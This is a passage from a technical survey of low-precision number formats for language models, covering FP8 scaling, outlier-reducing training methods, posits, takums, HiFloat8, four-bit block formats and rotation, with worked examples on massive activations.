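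In a vector of 5,120 numbers, like that of Qwen3-32B, the peak would share its scale with 127 other values, and the remaining 39 groups would have their own scales. This would barely help a value of 12.4, which E4M3 already stores accurately next to the peak, but it would preserve many values that a scale of 78.9 rounds to zero. Because each group needs less range, DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients too, instead of the less precise E5M2. When the developers tried 128 × 128 blocks for activations as well, training became unstable. One possible reason is that such a block covers 128 tokens, so a spike on one token affects the precision of the others.

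DeepSeek also had to correct an error unrelated to outliers. On its Nvidia H800 processors, the units that multiply FP8 matrices add up the products with only about 14 bits of precision. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2 per cent. The software therefore moves each partial sum to a 32-bit register after 128 products, a convenient point to apply that group's scale as well.

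DeepSeek-V3 kept the embeddings, the output layer, the normalisations, the attention calculation and the gates that choose experts in 16 or 32 bits, so it is evidence for mixing FP8 with higher precision, not for using FP8 everywhere. The developers compared this mix with bfloat16 on two smaller models, of 16 and 230 billion weights according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), and the loss differed by less than 0.25 per cent. Those runs lasted about a trillion tokens, past the point where the Llama 2 run failed, but DeepSeek did not train a bfloat16 copy of the full model.

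Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue in *To FP8 and Back Again* that DeepSeek would not have needed to write custom software if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to be economical. The argument is indirect, since a company may also want a safety margin in a very expensive training run.

Two methods from 2025 change the network so that it can use simpler scaling. *μnit Scaling* keeps activations near a standard size from the start. A sum of $n$ independent products, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of $n$, so dividing each layer's output by $\sqrt{n}$ restores a variance of 1. The software can then convert values to FP8 without measuring their maximum. In models with 1 to 13 billion weights, training was 25 to 33 per cent faster than in bfloat16, and quality matched or exceeded that of standard models. A standard 13B model failed to converge properly in FP8.

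Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, moved the normalisations within each layer. According to *Apertus*, this greatly reduced large activations and allowed even the attention calculation, which DeepSeek had kept in higher precision, to run stably in FP8.

### TWEO: a penalty on large activations

A more direct approach is to penalise large activations during training. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO* (short for "Transformers Without Extreme Outliers"), add one term to the training loss:

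$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|A^{(l)}|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ holds the output activations of layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and the usual settings are $\tau = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. Because of the fourth power, the penalty hardly affects ordinary values. A single activation of 20 among a million zeros would add about 0.00002 to the loss, while one of 1,000 would add 123. Without the penalty, the loss of a small GPT-2 model is about 3, so such a spike could not reduce it enough to offset the penalty.

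Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch, with and without the penalty:

| Model size | 16 bits, standard | 16 bits, TWEO | FP8, standard | FP8, TWEO | Peak, standard | Peak, TWEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 20.04 | 18.68 | 169.81 | 19.26 | 823 | 17 |
| 350M | 16.77 | 15.18 | 127.34 | 15.64 | 24,563 | 19 |
| 774M | 14.78 | 13.79 | 178.66 | 13.89 | 32,361 | 18 |
| 1.6B | 13.84 | 12.39 | 93.28 | 12.58 | 32,889 | 19 |
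| 7B | – | – | 67.12 | 12.02 | – | 20 |

The columns for 16 bits and FP8 give perplexity, and the peaks are the largest activations during training. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some models, such as 13.01 instead of 12.58 for the 1.6B model in FP8. The standard models collapsed in FP8 under deliberately harsh conditions. Each tensor had a single scale based on the last 16 training steps, and even the normalisations and the output layer ran in FP8. A standard model would therefore do better with a more careful recipe than the table suggests.

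The 16-bit columns are better evidence on whether models need spikes. At all four sizes with a 16-bit comparison, the model trained without extreme values predicted text better than the standard one. However, these models are small and of an older design, and the 7B model has no 16-bit counterpart. The result also concerns only the absolute size of the peaks. Normalisation preserves the ratio between channels, so an activation of 20 among very small values could still create an attention sink.

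TWEO also reduced the rise in perplexity from later conversion to INT8. With a single static scale per tensor for activations and for weights, perplexity rose from 12.39 to 13.09 in the 1.6B TWEO model and from 13.84 to 1,873 in the standard one. SmoothQuant lowered the standard model's perplexity to 14.81, but only when the residual stream stayed in 16 bits. When Liang and colleagues quantised the residual stream too, perplexity rose to 1,877. SmoothQuant's scales apply inside the blocks and leave the peaks in the stream unchanged.

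Liang and colleagues argue that extreme values don't depend on the data. Qwen2.5-0.5B produced activations above 1,000 even when they replaced its input with random noise, while an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. The trained weights can therefore produce spikes without meaningful input, much as almost any token at the start of a text produces one in Llama 2 7B. The training data may still have helped shape those weights.

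Spikes don't require SwiGLU either, since GPT-2 has them without using it. In an image model with an ordinary feed-forward block, Liang and colleagues traced an activation of 880 to one direction in which the input and both weight matrices were aligned. Multiplying the three factors for that direction gave 938, and including the activation function between the matrices gave 884.

### Gated attention

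Gated attention makes spikes less useful to the model instead of penalising them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token. This lets a head reduce its output without an attention sink.

The team, most of whom work at Alibaba, trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights on 400 billion tokens:

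| Gate | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each number in a head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head's output | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the values, before attention combines them | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

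The first two gates nearly removed the attention sink and shrank the spikes to about a tenth of their size, while perplexity improved. Extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement, because one gate per head added only 1.6 million weights, and a model without gates but with 400 million extra weights reached a perplexity of only 5.964. At this scale too, a model can predict text well without large spikes or strong sinks.

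Gating the values reduced the spikes almost as much but left a substantial sink, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without large spikes. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 had little effect, which supports the idea that spikes and sinks help an attention head contribute almost nothing when it has no relevant information to add.

Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, a high learning rate made the ungated version diverge, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in bfloat16, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the gate's other effects. They did not train in FP8, so a benefit in that format is plausible but untested.

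Both teams trained their models from scratch, so neither result shows how to remove spikes from an already trained model such as Llama 2, whose later layers rely on them. Liang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning existing models to remove the spikes as a next step.

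## Posits, takums and HiFloat8: formats whose precision varies with size

E4M3 rounds 2.3 and 400 with about the same relative error, but its range ends at 448. Formats with tapered precision have the most fraction bits for numbers near 1 and gradually fewer as numbers become very large or very small. This makes their range much wider but the rounding near its ends very coarse. Posits are the best-known example. Muller (2021), in *Advertising Tips for Computer Number System Designers*, describes them as a descendant of an older design by Morris. He explains that such formats are based on the idea that tiny and huge numbers need less accuracy and occur less often.

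Tapered formats seem to suit networks with rare large activations, and *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) offers some evidence from BERT. Some layers had the lowest rounding error with four exponent bits, while the others did better with two or three, which left more bits for the fraction. Clipping the outliers reduced accuracy significantly. A tapered format can provide both the range some layers need and the resolution others need in 8 bits, but only by storing the largest activations least accurately.

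### The four fields of a posit

Hunhold (2024), in *Beating Posits at Their Own Game*, gives the encoding, which has two exponent bits at every length, as in the 2022 posit standard. For a positive posit of $n$ bits, the fields are:

1. The sign is a single 0.
2. The regime is a run of $k$ identical bits followed by one opposite bit. A run of ones means $r = k-1$, and a run of zeros means $r = -k$.
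3. The exponent $e$ is a two-bit whole number from 0 to 3.
4. The fraction $f$ fills the remaining $n-k-4$ bits and lies between 0 and 1.

The value is

$$v = (1+f) \times 2^{4r+e}$$

The pattern 01011100 has sign bit 0. Its regime bits, 10, start with a single 1, so $r = 0$. The exponent bits 11 give $e = 3$, and the fraction bits 100 give $f = 0.5$. The value is $1.5 \times 2^3 = 12$.

Each additional 1 in the regime multiplies the value by 16 and takes a bit from the fraction. Once the fraction has no bits left, the regime takes bits from the exponent too, and the missing exponent bits count as zeros. The largest 8-bit posit is 01111111. Its run of seven ones gives $r = 6$, so its value is $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. The largest $n$-bit posit is $2^{4(n-2)}$.

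From 1 upwards, 8-bit posits have the following precision:

| Size of the number | Fraction bits | Example of two neighbours | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 3 | 12 and 13 | 6% |
| 16 to 256 | 2 | 192 and 224 | 11% |
| 256 to 4,096 | 1 | 2,048 and 3,072 | 20% |
| 4,096 to 65,536 | 0 | 32,768 and 65,536 | 33% |
| 65,536 to 1,048,576 | 0 | 262,144 and 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 1,048,576 to 16,777,216 | 0 | 1,048,576 and 16,777,216 | 300% |

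Below 1 the fraction shrinks in the same way. E4M3 has three fraction bits from 1/64 to 448, so in that range an 8-bit posit is never more accurate than E4M3 and is often less accurate. The posit's advantage is its dynamic range of $2^{48}$, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, compared with 229,376 for E4M3. An 8-bit posit with one exponent bit would have four fraction bits between 1/4 and 4, one more than E4M3, but its largest value would be 4,096.

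### The largest activations as posits

In an unscaled 8-bit posit, Qwen3-32B's peak of 35,328 becomes 32,768, which is 7 per cent too small, and the median of 12.4 becomes 12. Unscaled E5M2 gives the same two results. The formats differ above 57,344, the largest value E5M2 can represent. Gemma 3 27B's peak of 696,320 lies between the posits 262,144 and 1,048,576 and rounds to the larger one, which is about 51 per cent too large.

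At this size, the bit that decides the rounding belongs to the exponent, so the boundary between two neighbouring values is their geometric mean rather than their midpoint (Gustafson, 2025, *Understanding Bankers' Rounding for Posits*). Gemma 2 27B's peak of 157,696 lies between 65,536 and 262,144, whose geometric mean is 131,072. It therefore rounds up to 262,144, which is 66 per cent too large, although 65,536 is closer.

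An error in a peak can also affect the ordinary values. In Gemma 3 27B, the peak almost completely determines the vector's root mean square, so if the peak is 51 per cent too large, normalisation divides every coordinate by a number about 51 per cent too large. This nearly corrects the peak but shrinks the ordinary values by about a third. It is unknown whether a model tolerates this, because replacing the massive activations in Llama 2 with their means changed those activations by only a few per cent, too little to test an error of this size.

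A scale reduces the error. Dividing Gemma 3's vector by 256 lowers the peak to 2,720, where posits have one fraction bit. Multiplying by 256 after rounding gives a peak of 786,432, an error of 13 per cent. The vector's median of 31.2 becomes 32 with or without the scale. A scale in E4M3 is meant to keep values inside the range, but in a posit it also determines which values get the most precision.

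Posits are more accurate if the conversion happens after normalisation. Before normalisation, Llama 2 7B's pair of spikes, 2,622 and 1,547, would become 3,072 and 1,536 in 8-bit posits, which turns the vector by about 4 degrees. After normalisation, the pair is 55 and 33, which both posits and E4M3 store as 56 and 32.

Posits compare better at 16 bits. A 16-bit posit has 11 fraction bits between 1 and 16 and loses one each time the number grows sixteenfold, while bfloat16 has 7 throughout its normal range. The posit therefore has more fraction bits from 1 to $2^{16}$, the same number from there to $2^{20}$, and fewer above that.

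Every peak listed in Chen and colleagues' survey lies below $2^{20}$, so a 16-bit posit would store each one at least as accurately as bfloat16. The posit represents both 35,328 and 696,320 exactly and stores 12.4 as 12.398, while bfloat16 stores it as 12.375. Small additions to a large channel can still be lost to rounding. Near 35,328, adjacent posit values are 128 apart, half the spacing of bfloat16, so adding 12.4 leaves the stored value unchanged.

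### The dispute over scale

Gustafson and Yonemoto (2017), in *Beating Floating Point at its Own Game*, presented posits as a direct replacement for standard floating point. They claimed larger range, higher accuracy and simpler hardware for the same number of bits, and suggested that a 32-bit posit could sometimes replace a 64-bit float. The accuracy claim depends on the sizes of the values in a calculation. If most are near 1, the extra fraction bits that posits have there matter more than the accuracy they give up at sizes that rarely occur.

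De Dinechin and colleagues (2019), in *Posits*, object that this gives up a property on which much numerical software relies. In floating point with $m$ fraction bits, the computed result of an operation $\circ$ satisfies

$$\text{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le 2^{-(m+1)}$$

as long as it stays in the normal range. Multiplying all the inputs of a calculation by 1,024 leaves its relative errors unchanged. No comparable bound holds for posits, because the largest value of $|\delta|$ depends on the size of the result: in 8 bits it grows from 6 to 300 per cent. De Dinechin and colleagues call this loss of scale invariance "extremely dangerous" if posits were to replace floating point completely. They suggest that programs could store numbers as posits and compute with them in floating point.

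Muller shows how easy it is to pick an example that favours either posits or floats. One example starts with 1.5, takes the square root 15 times, and then squares the result 15 times. Exact arithmetic would return 1.5. A 32-bit posit gives 1.49967, which is much closer than the 1.49517 from a 32-bit float. Another example starts with 1.0625, squares it 10 times, and then takes 10 square roots. This time the float returns exactly 1.0625, while the posit returns 1.0624947. The intermediate values stay near 1 in the first example but grow to almost $10^{27}$ in the second, where a 32-bit posit has only five fraction bits left and a 32-bit float still has 23. Muller says that such toy examples prove nothing and that the better format depends on the problem.

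Floating point also loses its error bound outside its normal range. Gemma 3's peaks, for example, overflow to infinity in float16, and a posit with a 51 per cent error is more informative than infinity. The strength of this argument for posits depends on the number of bits. E4M3 keeps its 6 per cent bound from 1/64 to 448, a ratio of 28,672, while an 8-bit posit keeps the same bound only from 1/16 to 16, a ratio of 256. With 16 bits, a posit has at least seven fraction bits over a range with a ratio of about $10^{12}$, whereas float16 has ten over a range with a ratio of about $10^9$.

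The dispute is partly about who would do the scaling. Muller notes that a programmer could keep intermediate results at moderate sizes by inserting scale factors, but that doing so is tedious and error-prone. A programmer willing to do it might as well use fixed-point numbers or a float with a smaller exponent field. Neural-network software calculates scales automatically, so the effort matters less there. But a posit that needs a scale loses one of its main advantages, and E4M3 with a suitable scale already represents the Qwen3-32B pair more accurately.

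### Silent saturation and visible infinity

A finite posit result never overflows. If it is too large, it becomes the largest posit, and if it is nonzero but too small, it becomes the smallest nonzero posit instead of zero. PositHub's *RISC-V Proposed Extension* applies the same rule to conversions, so a 64-bit integer beyond the range becomes the largest posit. Posits reserve one pattern, NaR ("not a real"), for results that are not real numbers, such as a division by zero. According to a passage of the standard quoted in *Posit Standard (2022)*, NaR becomes NaN when software converts it to ordinary floating point.

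Hunhold defends saturation by arguing that its error is always smaller than the potentially infinite error of an overflow, and that it keeps tiny numbers from becoming zero. This argument is reasonable for a program that must produce some answer, but weaker for a test, where an infinity is useful information.

If a program stored the squares for Qwen3-32B's normalisation as 8-bit posits, the square of 35,328, about 1.25 billion, would saturate at 16.8 million. Leaving aside other rounding errors, the root mean square over 5,120 channels would come out as 57 instead of 494, so every normalised value would be 8.6 times too large. The program would give no warning because these values would still be finite. In float16, the same square would be infinite, and the output would contain NaN. Sensible designs calculate these sums in a wider format.

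Averages make silent errors especially hard to find. If one text in 10,000 causes saturation and its loss rises by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0001, which is too little to notice, whereas a single NaN would turn the whole average into NaN. Infinity is therefore better than saturation for finding rare failures before deployment. Once a system is in use, saturation may be preferable if the model tolerates it.

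FP8 hardware that follows the OCP standard has both modes, so developers can test with visible overflow and deploy with saturation, although the deployed system then behaves differently from the tested one on inputs that overflow. Posits have only the saturating mode. A posit processor could instead record the smallest and largest magnitudes it encounters, and a programmer could check after a test whether either had reached the limit. For 8-bit posits, this check would be imprecise, because results above 4.2 million round to the largest value even when they are within range.

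In 8-bit posits, coarse rounding is a more likely problem than saturation. Their largest value is 24 times Gemma 3 27B's peak activation, so known activations would rarely reach it. Rounding becomes coarse at much smaller values and, like saturation, happens without warning.

### Transformers with 8-bit posits

The most relevant experiment with posits compares them with FP8 in transformers for small devices. In 2024 Yu, Prabhu and colleagues (code available as *quantized training*) ran inference in both formats without scaling factors. They converted all operations, whereas earlier work had usually converted only the inputs of matrix multiplications. To limit the loss of accuracy, they fused operations, carrying out several in a row without rounding each intermediate result to 8 bits. Both formats stayed within 1 per cent of bfloat16's accuracy.

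The team also fine-tuned models in both formats using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Accuracy in both formats was again comparable to bfloat16. The code reproduces these experiments on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card without posit arithmetic, so the accuracy results come from simulation.

In the accelerator designs the team compared, posits reduced chip area by 30 per cent and power by 26 per cent relative to bfloat16, while FP8 reduced them by 34 and 32 per cent. Posits did better in the vector unit, which handles softmax and other element-wise operations. A posit's bit pattern allows the exponential function and the reciprocal to be approximated with little computation, and the posit vector unit was on average 33 per cent smaller than the FP8 unit and used 35 per cent less power. The complete FP8 accelerator was still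 smaller, so the posit design must have lost that advantage elsewhere, probably in matrix multiplication.

These results show that 8-bit posits can work in a transformer, but not that they handle massive activations better than FP8. Unscaled FP8 worked about equally well, so the models probably did not depend on values that only a posit could represent. The comparison also provides little evidence about much larger language models, where values in a few channels can be thousands of times larger than the rest.

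*MINOTAUR* presents a posit-based chip for transformer inference and fine-tuning that keeps all its memory on the chip and performs 0.42 to 0.50 trillion operations per second per watt. *POSEIDON*, by Gopal, Rao and colleagues, proposes a general-purpose processor with posit arithmetic and a built-in transformer accelerator. Both designs are for small devices with limited power, where the activation peaks of a 27-billion-weight model are not the main concern.

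### Takums and bounded posits

The long regimes of very large and very small posits leave no room for a fraction. Hunhold's takums, named after the Icelandic for "limited range", avoid this by storing the length of the exponent in three bits instead of spelling it out as a run. A takum consists of a sign bit, a direction bit, three regime bits that give a number $r$ from 0 to 7, then $r$ bits for a whole number $c$, and finally $n-r-5$ bits for a fraction $m$. The value of a positive takum is

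$$v = \sqrt{e}^{\,c+m}, \qquad -255 \le c \le 254$$

where $e$ is Euler's number, 2.718, and not the exponent field of a posit.

A takum uses at most 12 bits for everything except the fraction, so a takum with $n \ge 12$ bits has at least $n-12$ fraction bits. Its range runs from about $4.2 \times 10^{-56}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{55}$, and extra bits add only precision. Hunhold chose this range partly based on physical quantities such as the mass of the universe and the cosmological constant, so it is far wider than a neural network needs.

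A 16-bit takum has between 4 and 11 fraction bits. Even with four, neighbouring values differ by a factor of $\sqrt{e}^{1/16}$, or 1.032, so the rounding error stays below about 1.6 per cent over the whole range. This partly answers De Dinechin and colleagues, because it restores a uniform error bound. The bound is about four times as loose as bfloat16's 0.4 per cent, but takums are more accurate than bfloat16 for values near 1.

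No such guarantee applies to 8-bit takums, which are shorter than the 12 bits needed for the other fields. They store 35,328 as 36,316, an error of only 3 per cent, because 35,328 happens to lie close to a representable value. The neighbouring values are 13,360 and 98,716, so other activations in this region could be stored as values up to 65 per cent too large.

Takums also make addition harder. Multiplying two numbers only requires adding their logarithms, but adding the numbers requires evaluating a function such as $\log(1+b^{-q})$, where $b$ is the base and $q$ is the difference between the two logarithms. Hunhold cites efficient lookup-table designs for numbers of up to 32 bits. A neural network performs about as many additions as multiplications, so the overall saving depends on how well such designs work in practice.

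The documentation page *Struct Posit* on Docs.rs describes bounded posits, which keep the ordinary posit layout but limit the length of the regime. In an $n$-bit format with two exponent bits, a regime of at most $R$ bits, including the bit that ends the run, leaves at least $n-R-3$ bits for the fraction. The range extends from about $2^{-4R}$ to $2^{4R}$.

Limiting the regime prevents the coarsest rounding but lowers the largest value a format can represent. With 16 bits and $R = 6$, every number would have at least seven fraction bits, the number bfloat16 has, and the range would reach almost $2^{24}$, enough for every peak in the survey. With 8 bits and $R = 4$, every number would have at least one fraction bit, but the largest value would be 49,152. Qwen3-32B's peak would still fit, while Gemma 3 27B's would saturate at 7 per cent of its size.

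### HiFloat8

Huawei designed HiFloat8 for its Ascend chips. Its designers, Luo, Zhang and colleagues, liked the tapered precision of posits but argued in *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (2024) that 8-bit posits balance it badly for training. They also say that 16-bit posits lost out to float16 and bfloat16 because they needed more hardware and made training hardly more accurate. These are a competitor's judgements, though the claim about hardware agrees with the comparison by Yu, Prabhu and colleagues.

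HiFloat8 replaces the regime with a "dot" field of two to four bits, which gives the width of the exponent field. The exponent's leading one is implicit and not stored. For example, the number 12 has the pattern 00101100. The sign is 0, the dot field 01 specifies two exponent bits, the exponent bits 01 represent 3, and the fraction 100 represents 0.5.

In HiFloat8, numbers from 1/8 to 16 have three fraction bits, those from 16 to 256 have two, and larger ones have one. The largest finite value is 32,768, the next bit pattern represents infinity, and saturation is optional. HiFloat8 has a smaller range than an 8-bit posit, but it has a fraction bit between 4,096 and 32,768, where the posit has none.

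Without a scale, these formats give the following results:

| Format | 35,328 | 12.4 | 696,320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit posit | 32,768 | 12 | 1,048,576 |
| 8-bit takum | 36,316 | 12.2 | 729,416 |
| HiFloat8 | 32,768 | 12 | infinity or 32,768 |
| 16-bit posit | 35,328 | 12.398 | 696,320 |
| 16-bit takum | 35,336 | 12.399 | 696,014 |

If HiFloat8 rounds near its limit as other floating-point formats do, its non-saturating mode turns any result of 40,960 or more into infinity. That would include gpt-oss-20b's peak activation of 43,008, which is within the range of an 8-bit posit.

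No hardware for HiFloat8 existed when Luo and colleagues tested it, so they simulated it by rounding values in existing 16- or 32-bit calculations. They trained both image networks and language models. The image classifier ResNet50 reached 77.39 per cent accuracy in HiFloat8 and 77.36 per cent in float16, while MobileNet-V2 reached 72.10 per cent in HiFloat8 and 72.41 per cent in float16. Converting an already trained ResNet50 directly to HiFloat8 reduced its accuracy from 76.13 to 74.85 per cent, and using a separate scale for each tensor raised it to 75.44 per cent.

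The differences were also small in language model training. A 7-billion-weight LLaMA model reached a perplexity of 8.28 in HiFloat8 and 8.25 in float16 after 14.8 billion tokens. But no HiFloat8 run exceeded 21.3 billion tokens, far too few to rule out a failure like the one in Fishman and colleagues' FP8 run, which came only after about 200 billion.

Converting trained language models produced much larger differences:

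| Model | float16 | HiFloat8, no scale | HiFloat8, one scale per tensor | HiFloat8 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.13 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| OPT-13B | 8.64 | 9.11 | 9.08 | 8.72 |
| OPT-66B | 7.74 | 106.9 | 8.16 | 7.92 |

In OPT-66B, using a scale for each tensor reduced perplexity on WikiText from 106.9 to 8.16. The software tested combinations of activation and weight scales, each a power of two between 1/16 and 32, and kept the combination with the smallest error in the layer's output.

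This is a practical example of De Dinechin and colleagues' warning that, in a tapered format, multiplying a tensor by a small power of two can decide whether a model works. Luo and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the failure. It may have been OPT's known outlier features, but HiFloat8 also gives small weights fewer fraction bits, and the scales changed the magnitudes of both.

### The February 2026 evaluation

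In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (February 2026), Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, another Huawei team, tested HiFloat8 on two newer language models, Qwen3-8B and Huawei's own openPangu-7B. They also tested HiFloat4, a 4-bit relative that uses block scaling. They first compared the ratio of signal power to error power in Qwen3-8B. Here INT8 used one scale per weight channel and one per activation token, and "scaled" HiFloat8 was scaled similarly.

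| Rank | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | INT8 | scaled HiFloat8 and block-scaled E4M3 |
| 2 | scaled HiFloat8 and block-scaled E4M3 | E4M3 |
| 3 | E4M3 | unscaled HiFloat8 |
| 4 | unscaled HiFloat8 and E5M2 | INT8 |
| 5 | – | E5M2 |

The values in a network don't necessarily cluster near 1. Most weights in Qwen3-8B, for example, lie between $2^{-9}$ and $2^{-5}$, where HiFloat8 has only one or two fraction bits, so unscaled HiFloat8 stores them poorly. Scaling the weights moves them into a range that HiFloat8 represents more accurately.

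Zhao and colleagues scaled activations so that the largest value became 4. With this scaling, HiFloat8 stores the peak of the Qwen3-32B pair exactly and returns the median of 12.4 as 12.9, because the scaled median falls in a range where HiFloat8 has only one fraction bit. E4M3, scaled so that the largest value becomes 448, returns the median as 12.3. HiFloat8 therefore preserves both values but doesn't improve on E4M3 for this pair.

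The accuracy tests included E4M3 only with block scaling. On Qwen3-8B, simple rounding to INT8, block-scaled E4M3 and HiFloat8 gave perplexities of 9.63, 9.76 and 9.67 on WikiText, compared with 9.72 in bfloat16. Average accuracy on four question sets was 100.2, 100.0 and 99.7 per cent of the bfloat16 result. These differences are small, and some favour the 8-bit version over bfloat16, so they don't show which format is best.

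In openPangu-7B, simple rounding lowered the same average by 0.5 per cent in INT8, 1.4 per cent in block-scaled E4M3 and 2.2 per cent in HiFloat8. With SmoothQuant, HiFloat8 scored highest, 1.4 per cent above bfloat16. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so this margin is probably due to chance variation in the tests.

None of these experiments separately measured what posits, takums or HiFloat8 do to massive activations. The OPT-66B result comes closest, but OPT is better known for outlier features than for isolated spikes. The conversion procedure that Zhao and colleagues print is also unsuitable for such a measurement, because it has no step for overflow. It converts 696,320 to 524,288, which HiFloat8 can't represent. The inputs to Qwen3-8B's matrix multiplications may never exceed 32,768, but if they did, a simulation that used the procedure exactly as printed would not show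 the overflow.

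## Four-bit block formats: MXFP4 and NVFP4

A four-bit number cannot cover the Qwen3-32B pair on its own. The usual four-bit element, E2M1, has a sign and eight magnitudes, which *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Larger magnitudes saturate at 6.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 get their range from block scaling, which confines most of the error caused by a large activation to its own block. Within that block, the activation affects at most 31 other values in MXFP4 and 15 in NVFP4.

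### How MXFP4 chooses its scale

MXFP4 is one of the formats that Rouhani and colleagues specify. The conversion has three steps:

1. The software divides the tensor into blocks of 32 values and finds the largest magnitude $m$ in each block.
2. It sets the block's scale to $S = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 m \rfloor - 2}$, the rule that Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *MX+*, give for this format.
3. It divides every value in the block by $S$ and rounds the result to the nearest E2M1 element.

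The MXFP4 scale takes 8 bits, all exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. Each block of 32 values shares one scale, which raises storage from 4 to 4.25 bits per value.

For the peak of 35,328, $\log_2 m$ is 15.1, so the scale is $2^{13}$, or 8,192. The scaled peak is 4.31, which rounds to 4 and decodes to 32,768, about 7 per cent too small. The smallest nonzero magnitude the block can represent is half the scale, 4,096, so every neighbour with a magnitude up to 2,048 rounds to zero.

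The rule can also clip the block maximum. The scaled maximum always lies between 4 and 8, a bound used in a proof in *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026). An element can hold at most 6, so a scaled maximum just below 8 loses almost 25 per cent. A maximum of 0.99, for example, scales to 7.92, is clipped to 6 and comes back as about 0.75. The 245,760 peak in Gemma 3 4B would come back as 196,608, which is 20 per cent too small. Ordinary rounding can also lose almost 20 per cent, as when a scaled maximum of 4.99 rounds to 4.

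Doubling the scale would avoid the clipping, since 0.99 would become 3.96 and round to 4, but it would also double the step size for every other value in the block.

### NVFP4's two scales

Nvidia introduced NVFP4 with its Blackwell processors. It uses the same elements in blocks of 16, and it stores each block's scale in E4M3, which can represent many values between powers of two. Because E4M3 has a limited range, the whole tensor also shares a 32-bit factor. *OCGQuant* (2026) gives the formulas:

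$$s_T = \frac{\max|X|}{6 \times 448}, \qquad s_i = \text{E4M3}\left(\frac{\max|X_i|}{6\, s_T}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s_T\, s_i\, \text{E2M1}\left(\frac{x}{s_T\, s_i}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the tensor and $X_i$ is one block. Storage takes 4.5 bits per value. *SharQ* (2026) points out that the scale's extra precision lets the software place almost every block maximum close to 6, which a power-of-two scale can't do.

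If 35,328 is the largest value in the tensor, $s_T$ is 13.14 and the scale of its block is 448. Six times their product of 5,888 is 35,328, so the format represents the peak almost exactly. Other values in the block with magnitudes up to 1,472 round to zero.

In another block, whose maximum is 12.4, the scale is 0.15625 and that maximum is decoded as 12.3. This matches the result from E4M3 with one scale per tensor, because NVFP4 effectively stores each block maximum in E4M3.

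| Format | 35,328 comes back as | Neighbours that become zero | 12.4 in the same block | 12.4 as the maximum of another block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32,768 | up to 2,048 | 0 | 12 |
| NVFP4 | 35,328 | up to 1,472 | 0 | 12.3 |

The tensor-wide factor can cause two problems. If the tensor's peak is 35,328, any block whose largest value is below about 0.08 gets a scale of zero, so all its values become zero. If the software fixes the factor in advance and a later input produces a peak twice as large, the block scale saturates, which halves the peak. MXFP4 avoids both problems because it scales each block independently.

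A massive activation rounds a few neighbouring values in its block to zero on one or two tokens. An outlier feature can do this to the same neighbours on nearly every token, because it stays in the same channel. Smaller blocks reduce the number of values lost in both cases.

Huawei's HiFloat4 addresses this with three levels of scaling inside a block and no tensor-wide factor. Zhao and colleagues compared the three formats on activations from Qwen3-8B. HiFloat4 used more distinct values than MXFP4, but NVFP4 reproduced the original activations most faithfully. They conclude that the main difficulty in four-bit inference is outliers that change from input to input.

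### Spreading a spike by rotation

Rotation methods mix the channels before rounding, so that no single channel stays much larger than the others. They use an orthogonal matrix $R$, whose inverse is its transpose:

$$Y = XW = (XR)(R^{\top}W)$$

Before rounding, the product is unchanged. The software then rounds $XR$ and $R^{\top}W$ instead of $X$ and $W$. The usual choice is a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ channels. With four channels it can be

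$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $(2, 100, -4, 6)$ has a spike of 100. Multiplying it by $H$ gives $(52, -54, 50, -44)$. In four-bit integers with seven steps on each side of zero, this reduces the step from 14.3 to 7.7. Without rotation, 2, −4 and 6 all round to zero. Rounding the rotated vector and then rotating it back gives about $(0, 100, 0, 7.7)$, so of the three small values, only the 6 stays nonzero, at about 7.7.

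The benefit grows with the number of channels, $d$, because a value of $M$ adds only $\pm M/\sqrt{d}$ to each coordinate. An outlier of 40 among 4,096 channels adds about 0.6, which is small if the other values are around 1.

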